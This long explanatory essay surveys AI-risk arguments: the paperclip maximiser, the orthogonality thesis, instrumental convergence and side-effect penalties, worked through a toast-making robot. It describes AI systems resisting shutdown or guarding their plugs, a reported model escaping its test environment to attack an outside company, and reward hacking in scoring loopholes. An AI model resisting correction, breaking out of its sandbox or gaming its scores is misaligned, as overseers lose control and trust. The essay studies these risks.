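Students also disliked the phrase "rogue AI". They regarded a chatbot that contributes to a suicide, for example, as a defective product and held its maker responsible. They suspected AI companies of using the phrase to escape blame, as if Ford built a car with faulty brakes and then complained about "rogue cars". Their point about responsibility is reasonable, but it doesn't make the product less dangerous. One reader asked why a paperclip maximiser could not be a defective product. The instructor answered that the students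 thought a machine clever enough to harvest people's blood would be too clever to misread the request.

So the students seem to have used "defect" to mean a lack of ability. Their main example was someone letting a chatbot run a nuclear power station when it doesn't know how. They readily believed that a machine could cause a catastrophic accident without malice, as long as it was incompetent. This somewhat supports the idea that Myers and Everett's participants found the unintelligent OmegaAI dangerous because it might blunder.

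The summer class also discussed a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a hacking test and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. None of the students had heard of it, and they were unimpressed that a model told to hack had hacked. The instructor thinks they would have reacted differently if the model had been taking a physics exam and had broken out to steal the answers, or if it had done serious damage. The instructor also admits spending little time on the incident and perhaps not explaining it well.

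This account is one teacher's summary of a range of views and gives no counts, so it can't show how many students think this way. Students who volunteer to speak may differ from those who stay quiet, and the teacher acknowledges that the course probably influenced students' views. Another teacher, who had taught undergraduates about AI at a state school that year, replied that the belief that AI has no desires was fairly common there too, but some students had found the arguments for extinction risk convincing. A recent graduate who mostly knew computer science students worried about AI risk had not come across the belief that AI has no desires. The first teacher's account does show how several beliefs that a survey would record separately can support one another.

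### How people mishear the paperclip story

The instructor's students took the paperclip maximiser for a machine that misunderstands an order. McDonald, in *Alternative Thought Experiments for AI Safety*, warns that people who assume that intelligence includes a moral sense may instead see a machine "turning evil". They may then blame the machine for behaving immorally, when the story is meant to be about the people who gave it the wrong goal.

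McDonald suggests starting with birds instead. Staff at Puy du Fou, a French theme park, trained six rooks to put litter in a box that gave them a treat for each piece. Some of the birds dropped in bits of wood and collected the treat anyway. People don't expect rooks to have a sense of civic duty, so listeners are less likely to conclude that the birds have turned evil. However, the press report McDonald quotes describes the birds as trying to "trick" their trainer, so even this version invites talk of bad intentions. Because a rook can do little to get more treats, the example also leaves out the most disputed part of the paperclip story, which is how a modest goal could lead to enormous effects.

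*The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, an essay on LessWrong, criticizes a different misreading. In the usual telling, someone asks an AI for as many paperclips as it can get, and it takes the request literally. This makes the AI sound like an evil genie twisting its master's words, so listeners conclude that a more careful request would have been safe. The essay points out that the AI might ignore the request altogether. Training might have given it a goal nobody chose, so that it makes huge numbers of paperclips even when someone asks for ten, or for something unrelated, such as a holiday in Bali.

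The students' objection is strongest against the genie version, since a clever machine should be able to tell what an order means. It is much weaker when the machine understands the order but pursues something else. LessWrong has renamed its entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, after tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. Nobody would order those, so the new name makes the story harder to mistake for one about a badly worded request.

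Writers who explain AI risk to the public often try to counter the idea that a machine must be evil to be dangerous. Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* calls evil a red herring and adds that "the real worry isn't malevolence, but competence." TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026) also stresses that the paperclip machine need not be malevolent or conscious, only capable and single-minded. The title of Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More Fantasia Than Terminator* uses a more familiar image, from the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and the room floods because he can't make it stop. The broom bears him no ill will, but it isn't clever enough to tell when the job is done. The image therefore does little to answer the students.

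### Experts disagree about the same things

Some of these reactions are also common among people who build AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, two-thirds of them academic researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and about one in ten replied. People with strong feelings about AI risk may have been more likely to reply.

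Field describes two outlooks among experts. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The beliefs within each outlook tend to go together, but that doesn't mean every expert holds one outlook or the other. When asked whether future AIs will be tools without goals, 37 per cent agreed, and the average answer was almost exactly in the middle of the scale.

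Only 21 per cent of respondents said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. Another 63 per cent had never heard of the term or had only heard the name. These figures imply that at least 37 per cent had heard of it, although the paper's abstract puts that share at 21 per cent.

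Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with such ideas. Among those who knew the term, 29 per cent thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But only about 23 people knew the term, so the gap could easily be due to chance. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about its risks. Field had participants read a short article, usually one warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed.

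The belief that people can switch off a dangerous AI appears in all three groups. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents could not see why nobody would shut down the computer, the instructor's students thought an AI would stop when told, and 35 per cent of Field's experts agreed that we can always turn our AIs off. The percentages are not comparable, because the experts responded to a ready-made statement while the sceptics had to think of the point themselves. But since some experts share the belief, not knowing how AI works can't fully explain it.

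The expert survey has a gap similar to the one in the public polls. In Field's survey, 51 per cent of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. That wording suggests a machine that comes to value its own survival, whereas Omohundro's chess robot stays switched on only because it can't win games otherwise. The question does not show how many of the experts had this second reason in mind.

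## Arguments over whether intelligence settles what an agent wants

Many people who dismiss the toaster worry think a machine clever enough to be dangerous would see that toast isn't worth much harm, or would at least understand what the person asking for toast meant. The orthogonality thesis contradicts the idea that intelligence brings better goals, but it is compatible with the idea that a clever machine would understand its instructions, which needs separate treatment.

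### The thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Latitude and longitude are axes of this kind, because any latitude can go with any longitude.

Bostrom hedges the thesis with the words "more or less", which allows for some pairings of intelligence and goal that can't exist. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal or the processing power to use it in making decisions. A mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

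Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. With those exceptions, he argues that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". For AI that people could actually build, he says his arguments make this claim more likely but don't prove it, so he falls back on the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains final goals very little. His exceptions don't cover making toast, which is a simple goal that doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence.

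Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the work of giving AI systems the goals people intend), distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form holds that at least one possible agent design would pursue a given goal. The strong form adds that such an agent would need no special defects or complications, and that the goal would be exactly as hard for it as for any other agent. Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, for example, is impossible for every agent because the goal contradicts itself.

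People also use the orthogonality thesis, which is about what combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, to predict which ones AI developers will produce. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this to the word "orthogonal", which many people take to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll for the post, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. Possible combinations need not be equally likely. Every combination of latitude and longitude exists, but anyone who guessed where people live by picking combinations at random would usually pick a point in the sea.

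| Claim about a superintelligence that cares only about toast | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| It could exist | A proof that no highly capable planner can have this goal |
| It would be no harder to build than one with a better goal | Evidence that the goal makes a system less efficient, or doesn't survive the system's own reflection |
| Training would actually produce it | Evidence that real training methods lead to other goals |

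### Why a clever agent could have a pointless goal

The oldest argument for the thesis comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that it is raining won't make you take an umbrella unless you want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a robot could know exactly how much harm its toast-making did and have no motive to stop.

Arbital gives a more technical version of this argument. The question "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" has a factual answer, which doesn't depend on whether paperclips are worth having. A system could choose its actions by answering only questions like that. It would never consider ethics, so it would not hold mistaken views about it.

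Philosophers still disagree about Hume's theory of motivation, so Bostrom offers several ways for the thesis to survive if Hume was wrong. A strong enough desire might outweigh any belief that motivates by itself. A very intelligent system might never form such beliefs, or its mind might be so alien that it contains nothing like human beliefs and desires. Any of these would make a toast-loving superintelligence possible, but they don't establish how likely one is.

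Planning also seems to work in much the same way whatever it is for. A satnav that can find the quickest route to a hospital can also find a robber the quickest route to a bank. Armstrong extends the point by imagining an oracle, an AI that accurately predicts the consequences of any action. If the oracle were connected to a simple robot whose goal is to get toast, the robot could list its possible actions, ask the oracle how much toast each would yield, and pick the best. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence could not pursue toast has to explain why nobody could build this combination. It might be slow, because the robot has to come up with the plans itself, so the example is better evidence that such a system could exist than that it would be efficient.

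Arbital supports the strong form with a thought experiment in which aliens pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. We would study metals, build factories, and keep eating so that we could continue to work. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same planning problem and should be able to solve it equally well.

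However, the paid workers don't have to believe that paperclips matter. An agent that valued paperclips might need a blind spot to avoid noticing how pointless they are, and the blind spot might make it worse at thinking in general. Arbital accepts that, if so, the strong form would be false, but answers that an agent judges any change to its goals by its current goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to be killed. A paperclip maximiser would similarly refuse to become kinder, because that would lead to fewer paperclips.

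This explains why an agent would try to keep its goal, but not whether it could do so while learning and rewriting itself. Arbital cites mathematical designs for agents that can do this with any goal, though as of early 2017 they needed far more computing than was practical. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls 99 per cent confidence in the thesis far too high. He suggests that a large mind might contain many processes that tend to spread at the expense of its overall goal, and that it might have to work constantly to keep them in check. A mind that only wanted to expand its influence could avoid that work. Christiano thinks this sort of problem is more likely to affect a mind with human values than one that wants to make paperclips. If he is right, a failure of the thesis might be bad news, because the most efficient minds might be unable to have good goals.

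*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) looks at how engineers train real systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and learns to do more of whatever earns a high score. Engineers can choose almost any scoring rule, however silly, and training makes the system better at scoring well under it. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in endless circles because this earned more points than playing the game properly.

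Dung leaves open whether training on just any score could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. One reason for doubt comes from a commenter on the LessWrong post *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, who observes that rewarding an agent only for beating the video game Minecraft fails in practice. Agents do much better if they are also rewarded for exploring and collecting resources. A robot rewarded only for finished toast might have the same difficulty, since it could spend years in a kitchen before making its first slice. Its trainers would probably start rewarding it for finding bread, and it might then learn to hoard bread.

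### "That is stupid" and "it would get bored"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagine a "cube maximizer" that wants only to make as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. Many readers feel that such a machine must be stupid. *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, on the book's website, compares it to an excellent driver who doesn't want to go anywhere you would want to go. They argue that the machine is correctly working out which actions lead to the most cubes, not trying and failing to work out what it ought to do. It could understand human happiness perfectly and still see no reason to pursue it, because its only goal is to make cubes.

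*Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a similar answer to people who expect the machine to tire of cubes. Boredom is a feature of human minds, and an AI might not have it, or might find different things boring. One could object that boredom is useful because it makes people try new things, but Arbital's argument about curiosity applies here too. An agent can do research without enjoying it if it sees that the research will lead to more paperclips.

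Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in a footnote that the cube maximizer could also have many complicated preferences, satisfy most of them with the energy of a few stars, and spend everything else on cubes. A toast-making robot with many other interests could cause similar trouble if toast were the only thing it never had enough of.

These are good replies to the claim that a highly intelligent machine couldn't care only about making cubes. They don't do much to explain why such a machine would come to exist, because the example assumes from the start that the machine cares about cubes and not about people. Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that AI development is "vanishingly unlikely" to produce an AI that cares about having fun, but the cube example can't support that prediction.

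### If moral facts could move a machine

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Some of them reject the orthogonality thesis because they believe that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the moral facts, and that a rational agent who truly recognised a moral reason would act on it. On this view, a machine thousands of times cleverer than any human would realise that suffering matters and that some things, such as covering the planet in toast, are not worth doing.

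The argument is better than it may sound. A machine able to take over the world would have to master mathematics and logic, whose truths can't be observed. If it could discover those, it isn't obvious why it couldn't discover moral truths too. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser doesn't prove much, because we can also imagine a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution, even though we expect brilliant biologists to accept it. People have also used reflection to overcome some of their evolved instincts.

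The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and a realist might expect any fully rational agent to give it up. Bostrom replies that the man could still be superb at predicting and planning, which is all "intelligence" means in the thesis.

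A realist can respond that a mind that became vastly better at reasoning would presumably get better at moral reasoning too. Dung is willing to grant this, but he says a superintelligence could have moral competence without moral motivation. It might write the best ethics papers in the world and still not care what it ought to do.

The realist therefore needs moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the share who hold both views may be fairly small.

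Even if internalism is true, an intelligent machine might still be dangerous. Internalists generally agree that there could be a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and feels no inclination to follow it. They just say that the professor is using moral words skilfully rather than making genuine moral judgements. By the same reasoning, a machine that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips would not have made a genuine moral judgement, but Dung remarks that this is not comforting.

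Dung also discusses a more practical version of the objection, from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, so engineers might be unable to remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Dung answers that this is still about moral thinking, not motivation. His answer defends the claim that an amoral superintelligence could exist, but doesn't address what would usually happen. Most people acquire moral understanding and moral concern together, and a machine that learned from people might do the same.

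*Against Coercion* (2026) cautiously defends the realist hope. It gives AI "a decent chance" of discovering objective values, but no certainty, because nobody has settled what those values are or how to find them. It also describes another route, in which AI adopts the values that evolved in humans. The paper notes that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. A machine could therefore know the moral laws and still break them.

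Even if the realist argument were sound, it would establish less about a toast-making machine than people might expect. Morality doesn't forbid making toast, so a robot that discovered the moral truth could still want toast more than anything else it was free to pursue, but refuse to steal bread for it. Safety only requires the robot to behave well, which it could do without deciding that its goal was pointless.

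### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but doubt that it supports warnings about AI. They reconstruct the standard warning from the premises that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

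To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to look beyond a task to the wider situation. A Go program that considers only the board will never interfere with the power grid. But intelligence is compatible with any goal only if it means skill at reaching a goal that is already fixed. It is unclear why a machine that can look beyond the game and notice its power supply couldn't also ask whether the game is worth winning.

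Müller and Cannon list thoughts that an enormously capable Go program might have. People who warn about AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine could consider both thoughts and accept only one. It would accept that being turned off would stop it from winning, because that is true. But if it cares only about winning, then by its own measure nothing is more important. A highly intelligent machine would therefore reject the claim that something matters more than winning, just as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström sees no need for a second kind of intelligence,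 because he can't think of any form of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

Häggström thinks a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal but would hardly ever change it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers devoting itself to preserving ecosystems instead. It can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, so it keeps its original goal. He describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine agrees to care about ecosystems. If it agrees, it will get a heap of paperclips the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The machine accepts because changing its goal will lead to more paperclips.

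Part of this reply is unconvincing, because a machine that understands English knows that "important" doesn't mean "likely to win games of Go". Häggström could argue more convincingly, as Dung does, that the machine could agree that other things are more important in the ordinary sense and still keep playing. Müller and Cannon question whether anyone can have moral insight without moral motivation, so the dispute again depends on whether internalism is true.

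A biologist asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow outlook. He answered that its goal would then never have been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which his opponents doubt. The answer would fail if there were moral facts that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and that compelled it to act, a combination he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but thinks it deserves some probability, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

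The Tall Order might not save us either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that the true morality might be to create as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on it might convert all available matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which is unlikely to be human brains.

Müller and Cannon are right that people revise their goals after reflection. In one of their examples, an adult lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it. But this adult already cares about the child. People usually question one goal by appealing to others, and a machine that wanted only toast would have no others. Müller and Cannon's argument is stronger against a machine with many competing goals, because some of those goals could give it reasons to leave the bakery alone.

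### Knowing what someone meant

The belief that a clever machine would understand what we meant is about instructions, not moral truth. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore defends a version of it in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He discusses a story in which an AI with the goal of making people happy decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. The programmers protest that they never meant this. The AI goes ahead even though it knows that its reasoning can go wrong and has overwhelming evidence that the plan comes from a programming error.

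Loosemore calls this incoherent, because the AI knows that it is fallible but acts as if it were infallible. He argues that a machine that could ignore such a large inconsistency would surely have ignored others while it was developing, and would never have become intelligent enough to threaten anyone. He also thinks the story depends on one type of AI, which reasons by strict logic from a goal written as a statement. He prefers designs that weigh many weak considerations at once, as brains do, so that no single statement can force an absurd conclusion. Later developments in AI support him on this point, since the leading systems are now neural networks and cope well with loosely worded requests.

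The usual reply is that a machine can know what people want without caring. If the AI wrongly expects the drip to score highly on its measure of happiness, a clever machine would correct its reasoning. But if the programmers chose the wrong measure, the error is theirs, and the AI can agree that they meant something else and still have no reason to want what they meant. Similarly, people who know that sexual desire exists because it led to reproduction still use contraception without feeling that they have made a mistake.

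Loosemore would answer that programmers could simply build the AI to check its plans with them and to put their objections ahead of efficiency. That might well work, but the machine would then be safe because its programmers had given it the goal of respecting their intentions. Its intelligence would only help it work out what those intentions were.

Making a machine care about intentions used to look especially difficult because programmers would have to specify "do what we mean" before the system could understand the phrase. By the time it could, it would already have some other goal and no reason to change it.

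### What language models change

Language models mostly learn what people mean before they learn how to behave. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, which teaches it a great deal about what people mean. They then train it to behave in certain ways, and can reward it for acting on what it already understands. If you ask a current chatbot to plan a breakfast with as much toast as possible, you can expect it to suggest a large breakfast rather than propose taking bread from others.

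Developers don't train directly on intentions, however. The IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes common training methods as ways of satisfying human preferences, and notes that preferences differ from instructions, interests and values. A man might instruct a model to make as much toast as possible but prefer six slices. Two might be in his interest, and his values might rule out taking any from his neighbour. A model that learned only to please him would satisfy his preference for six slices but might neglect the rest.

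In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values from text along with knowledge. He adds that no intelligence could work without values, because there are far too many possible actions and consequences to calculate, so a system needs some sense of what is relevant.

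Heylighen is probably right that learning from human writing makes human-like values more likely. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values, and language models have made this claim much less obvious. But an agent can judge what is relevant without having moral values. A burglar has to know what a homeowner values, and a toast-making robot could judge relevance by what affects the supply of toast.

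*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a small example of how well language models handle badly specified goals. A model given the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible recognised that it should not pursue this at all costs and mentioned competing aims such as saving lives and preventing suffering. The paper contrasts this with a simple game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. It says any current language model could explain why that is a mistake.

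That is strong evidence that a model understands what people want, but weaker evidence that it is motivated to act on it. One conversation about curing cancer doesn't show what a model would do if it spent weeks working on a cure with access to laboratories and money. Training can teach a model both to understand people's wishes and to act on them, but developers choose what to reward. A company could train the same model to keep people talking for as long as possible, and the model's understanding of what they want would help it do that.

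### From possible goals to likely and dangerous ones

None of the arguments for the thesis shows that a superintelligence that cares only about toast is likely. Arbital calculates that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, and any one of them could be a counterexample to the claim that no mind has some property. But the entry acknowledges that a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that some minds believe two plus two is five. The number of possible minds also doesn't show which ones people will build, because developers don't choose them at random.

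*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several reasons why real systems might tend to have acceptable goals. Almost all developers want their systems to be compatible with human life, and giving them suitable goals might be fairly easy. Developers might mostly build services with limited tasks. It might also be difficult for a system to model social behaviour without acquiring some genuine sense of social responsibility. The post doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. For Armstrong, the main practical value of his thesis is to warn designers that they can't rely on intelligence to supply good goals and will have to work to instil them.

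The orthogonality thesis doesn't by itself imply that trivial goals are dangerous. It allows for a superintelligence that wants one slice of toast by eight o'clock and then nothing more, as well as one that wants toast without limit. It also allows for a kind superintelligence, which Arbital treats as one of the thesis's main implications. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) bases the case for danger on two further premises, that agents with most goals would find power useful and that a superhuman agent that valued power for this reason would put humanity at risk of catastrophe. A superintelligence that cared only about toast could be harmless if it already had all the bread it would ever want.

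## How a small task could lead to large actions, and how to keep it small

Suppose a household robot has to put one slice of toast on a plate by eight o'clock. It scores 1 if the toast is there in time and 0 if it isn't. The goal is trivial and bounded, since a second slice would add nothing to the score. A capable robot could still take extreme measures to secure that one slice, because it can never be certain of success.

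### The toast calculation

Bread can jam and fuses can blow. The table gives invented odds for four plans, each adding one measure to the plan above it.

| Plan | Chance of toast by eight | Gain from the added measure |
|---|---|---|
| Toast the bread | 0.98 | |
| Also get out a spare toaster | 0.995 | 0.015 |
| Also set up backup power | 0.999 | 0.004 |
| Also stop anyone from unplugging it | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |

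A plan's expected score is its average score over many mornings. Each morning scores either 1 or 0, so the expected score equals the chance of success. A maximiser is an agent that picks the available plan with the highest expected score, so it will choose the last plan and keep the family away from the plug to gain one extra slice every 2,000 mornings. If it thought of a fifth measure that raised the chance to 0.9996, it would add that too, so bounding the robot's score does not limit what it will do to earn it.

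This result depends on four conditions: the robot maximises its score, is uncertain of success, receives no penalty for side effects, and has a wide choice of actions.

If plain toasting never failed, all four plans would score exactly 1, so the robot would have no reason to take the extra measures or to avoid them. A kitchen toaster is safe because it can only lower and raise the bread, so it can't carry out the other three plans. Greater capability matters here because it makes more plans possible. If each measure carried a penalty, the robot would stop once the next measure's penalty was larger than the amount it added to the score. If the robot didn't maximise its score, it might settle for plain toasting, depending on how it chose between plans.

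### Paperclips, a cauldron and a cup of coffee

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips. In the version retold in AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), the machine makes them but is never completely sure that it has counted correctly. It keeps checking, and eventually converts the solar system into paperclip-counting equipment. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, makes the same point with only ten paperclips.

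Unlike the toast robot, which is uncertain about what will happen by eight, Bostrom's machine is uncertain about something it has already done, so finishing the job doesn't make it stop. But it would keep recounting forever only if recounting were completely free. Each check gains less than the one before, so even a tiny charge for electricity would eventually end the checking. A commenter on the reading-group guide objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising.

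Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, imagines that Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom from *Fantasia* has the job of filling one cauldron. The broom gets no extra credit for each bucket, but if it is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to become slightly more certain. It might fetch more water in case the cauldron has a leak, or in case "full" means a little above the brim.

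Soares identifies two mistakes in the broom's instructions. The score Mickey gives the broom leaves out everything else he cares about, such as a dry floor, and he tells it to make its expected score as high as possible. The second mistake makes a job with a natural end open-ended. Soares adds that a system with a modest overall goal could contain parts that maximise something else, such as the efficient use of memory, so checking the overall goal might not be enough.

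He also quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, to explain the first mistake. If a score depends on only some features of the world, a system that optimises it will often push the other features to extremes. In the toast example, the family's access to their own kitchen is one of those other features.

Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the online argument in which he gave it to Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. In Russell's simple model, the robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

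If the person would switch the robot off with probability *p*, and nothing else can go wrong, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and with probability 1 if it presses the button. Pressing carries no penalty, so the robot presses however small *p* is. If there were a penalty of *c* points for pressing, the robot would press only when *p* was larger than *c*.

Like Omohundro's chess robot, the coffee robot protects itself only for the sake of its task. The same reasoning is usually harmless. In another of Russell's examples, which Soares retells, a robot sent out for milk takes the safer of two routes because it must survive the trip to bring back the milk.

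The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that a real robot would risk retaliation if it attacked people, so attacking them would rarely be its best plan. Russell replied that he was describing the model as he had defined it. His model proves that a robot can resist being switched off without a survival instinct, but Zador is right that it can't show how often resisting would benefit a real robot. LeCun pointed out that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, though a machine that still doubts whether it has finished would keep that reason.

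One possible fix is to build the off switch into the score, so that the robot earns points for making toast while the switch is on and for shutting down once someone turns it off. Soares explains that this gives the robot a reason to influence the switch. If shutting down is easier than making toast, it will try to get someone to switch it off. Designers could adjust the score so that the robot expects the same score either way, but the robot would then act as if nobody would ever use the switch, and would let someone delete the switch from its program as useless code. In 2017 Soares knew of no method that avoided all these problems.

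### Charging for each extra measure

A more direct approach is to subtract a fixed cost for every measure beyond plain toasting:

expected score = chance of success − (cost per measure × number of extra measures)

With a cost of 0.005 per measure, the robot gets out the spare toaster and then stops.

| Plan | Chance of success | Score after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Toast the bread | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Spare toaster | 0.995 | **0.99** |
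| Spare toaster and backup power | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| All three measures | 0.9995 | 0.9845 |

Any penalty between 0.004 and 0.015 would have the same effect, so designers wouldn't need to set it exactly. The robot still maximises its objective and can choose from the same actions as before. This supports LeCun's view that simple safeguard terms in the objective can prevent the behaviour Russell describes.

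However, a small penalty only rules out measures with small benefits. If a forgetful family member unplugged the toaster one morning in twenty, stopping them would gain about 0.05, ten times the penalty.

Asking for greater reliability can have the same effect, even if the goal is still bounded and only about toast. Suppose the robot scores 1 only if toast arrives on time every morning for a year, each morning's outcome is independent of the others, and the penalty for each measure applies once. Plain toasting then has less than one chance in a thousand of success. A spare toaster and backup power raise the chance to 69 per cent, and stopping people from unplugging the toaster raises it to 83 per cent. Because that last measure now adds 14 percentage points, a penalty of half a point won't deter the robot from taking it.

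It is also hard to define what counts as one measure. If building a helper that did all three jobs counted as a single measure, that plan would score 0.9945, higher than the spare toaster. Designers therefore need to base the penalty on an action's effects on the world rather than on the number of steps the robot lists.

### Penalising side effects

One method of doing this, called attainable utility preservation, looks at how an action would change the robot's ability to do other things. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

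adjusted score = R(a) − λ × [ Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)| ÷ scale ]

R(a) is the ordinary score for action *a*, and a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. Designers choose several unrelated tasks, such as washing up and watering the plants. Qᵢ(a) is how well the robot could do at task *i* after taking action *a*. The formula adds up the changes from the baseline across all the tasks and divides by a scaling factor, which makes the result independent of the units. The number λ sets how strict the penalty is.

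Making toast hardly affects how well the robot could water the plants, but keeping everyone away from its plug would make it better at almost any task, because nobody could interrupt it. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it would penalise guarding the plug, and probably the all-purpose helper too.

Suppose the part in square brackets is 0.01 for plain toasting, 0.02 with the spare toaster, 0.1 with backup power as well and 0.4 with all three measures. If λ is 0.1, the plan with the spare toaster scores highest, at 0.993. If λ is 0.01, the robot sets up backup power too. If λ is 100, every plan scores below zero, so the robot does nothing.

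Overman and Bayati list three main limits of the original method: λ is difficult to choose, designers must calculate the best achievable result on each of the unrelated tasks, and the method offers no guarantee about how often harm will occur.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found a similar trade-off between safety and usefulness in language-model agents. The agents could grant each other favours, some of which would harm a team that wasn't present. A penalty for such harm reduced its rate on the risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5 per cent instead of 77.5, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Automatic feedback on errors caused by earlier actions looked more promising, because it seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant favours rather than refuse them.

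Penalties may also fail to change what a system is optimising. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested models in environments with loopholes in the scoring rules, and varied the penalty for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, from zero to twenty times the usual number of points. Heavier penalties and other restraints during training narrowed or slowed the model's exploration but did not fundamentally change its objective.

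Designers can't list every side effect in advance, so *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the language model identify the relevant safety constraints before it acts. The system then generates and recombines possible actions within those constraints. Wan and colleagues report that this reduces the harmful side effects of over-optimisation without retraining the model. A toast-making robot might identify beforehand, for example, that the family needs to use the kitchen. But the method wouldn't prevent a side effect if the model missed the relevant constraint.

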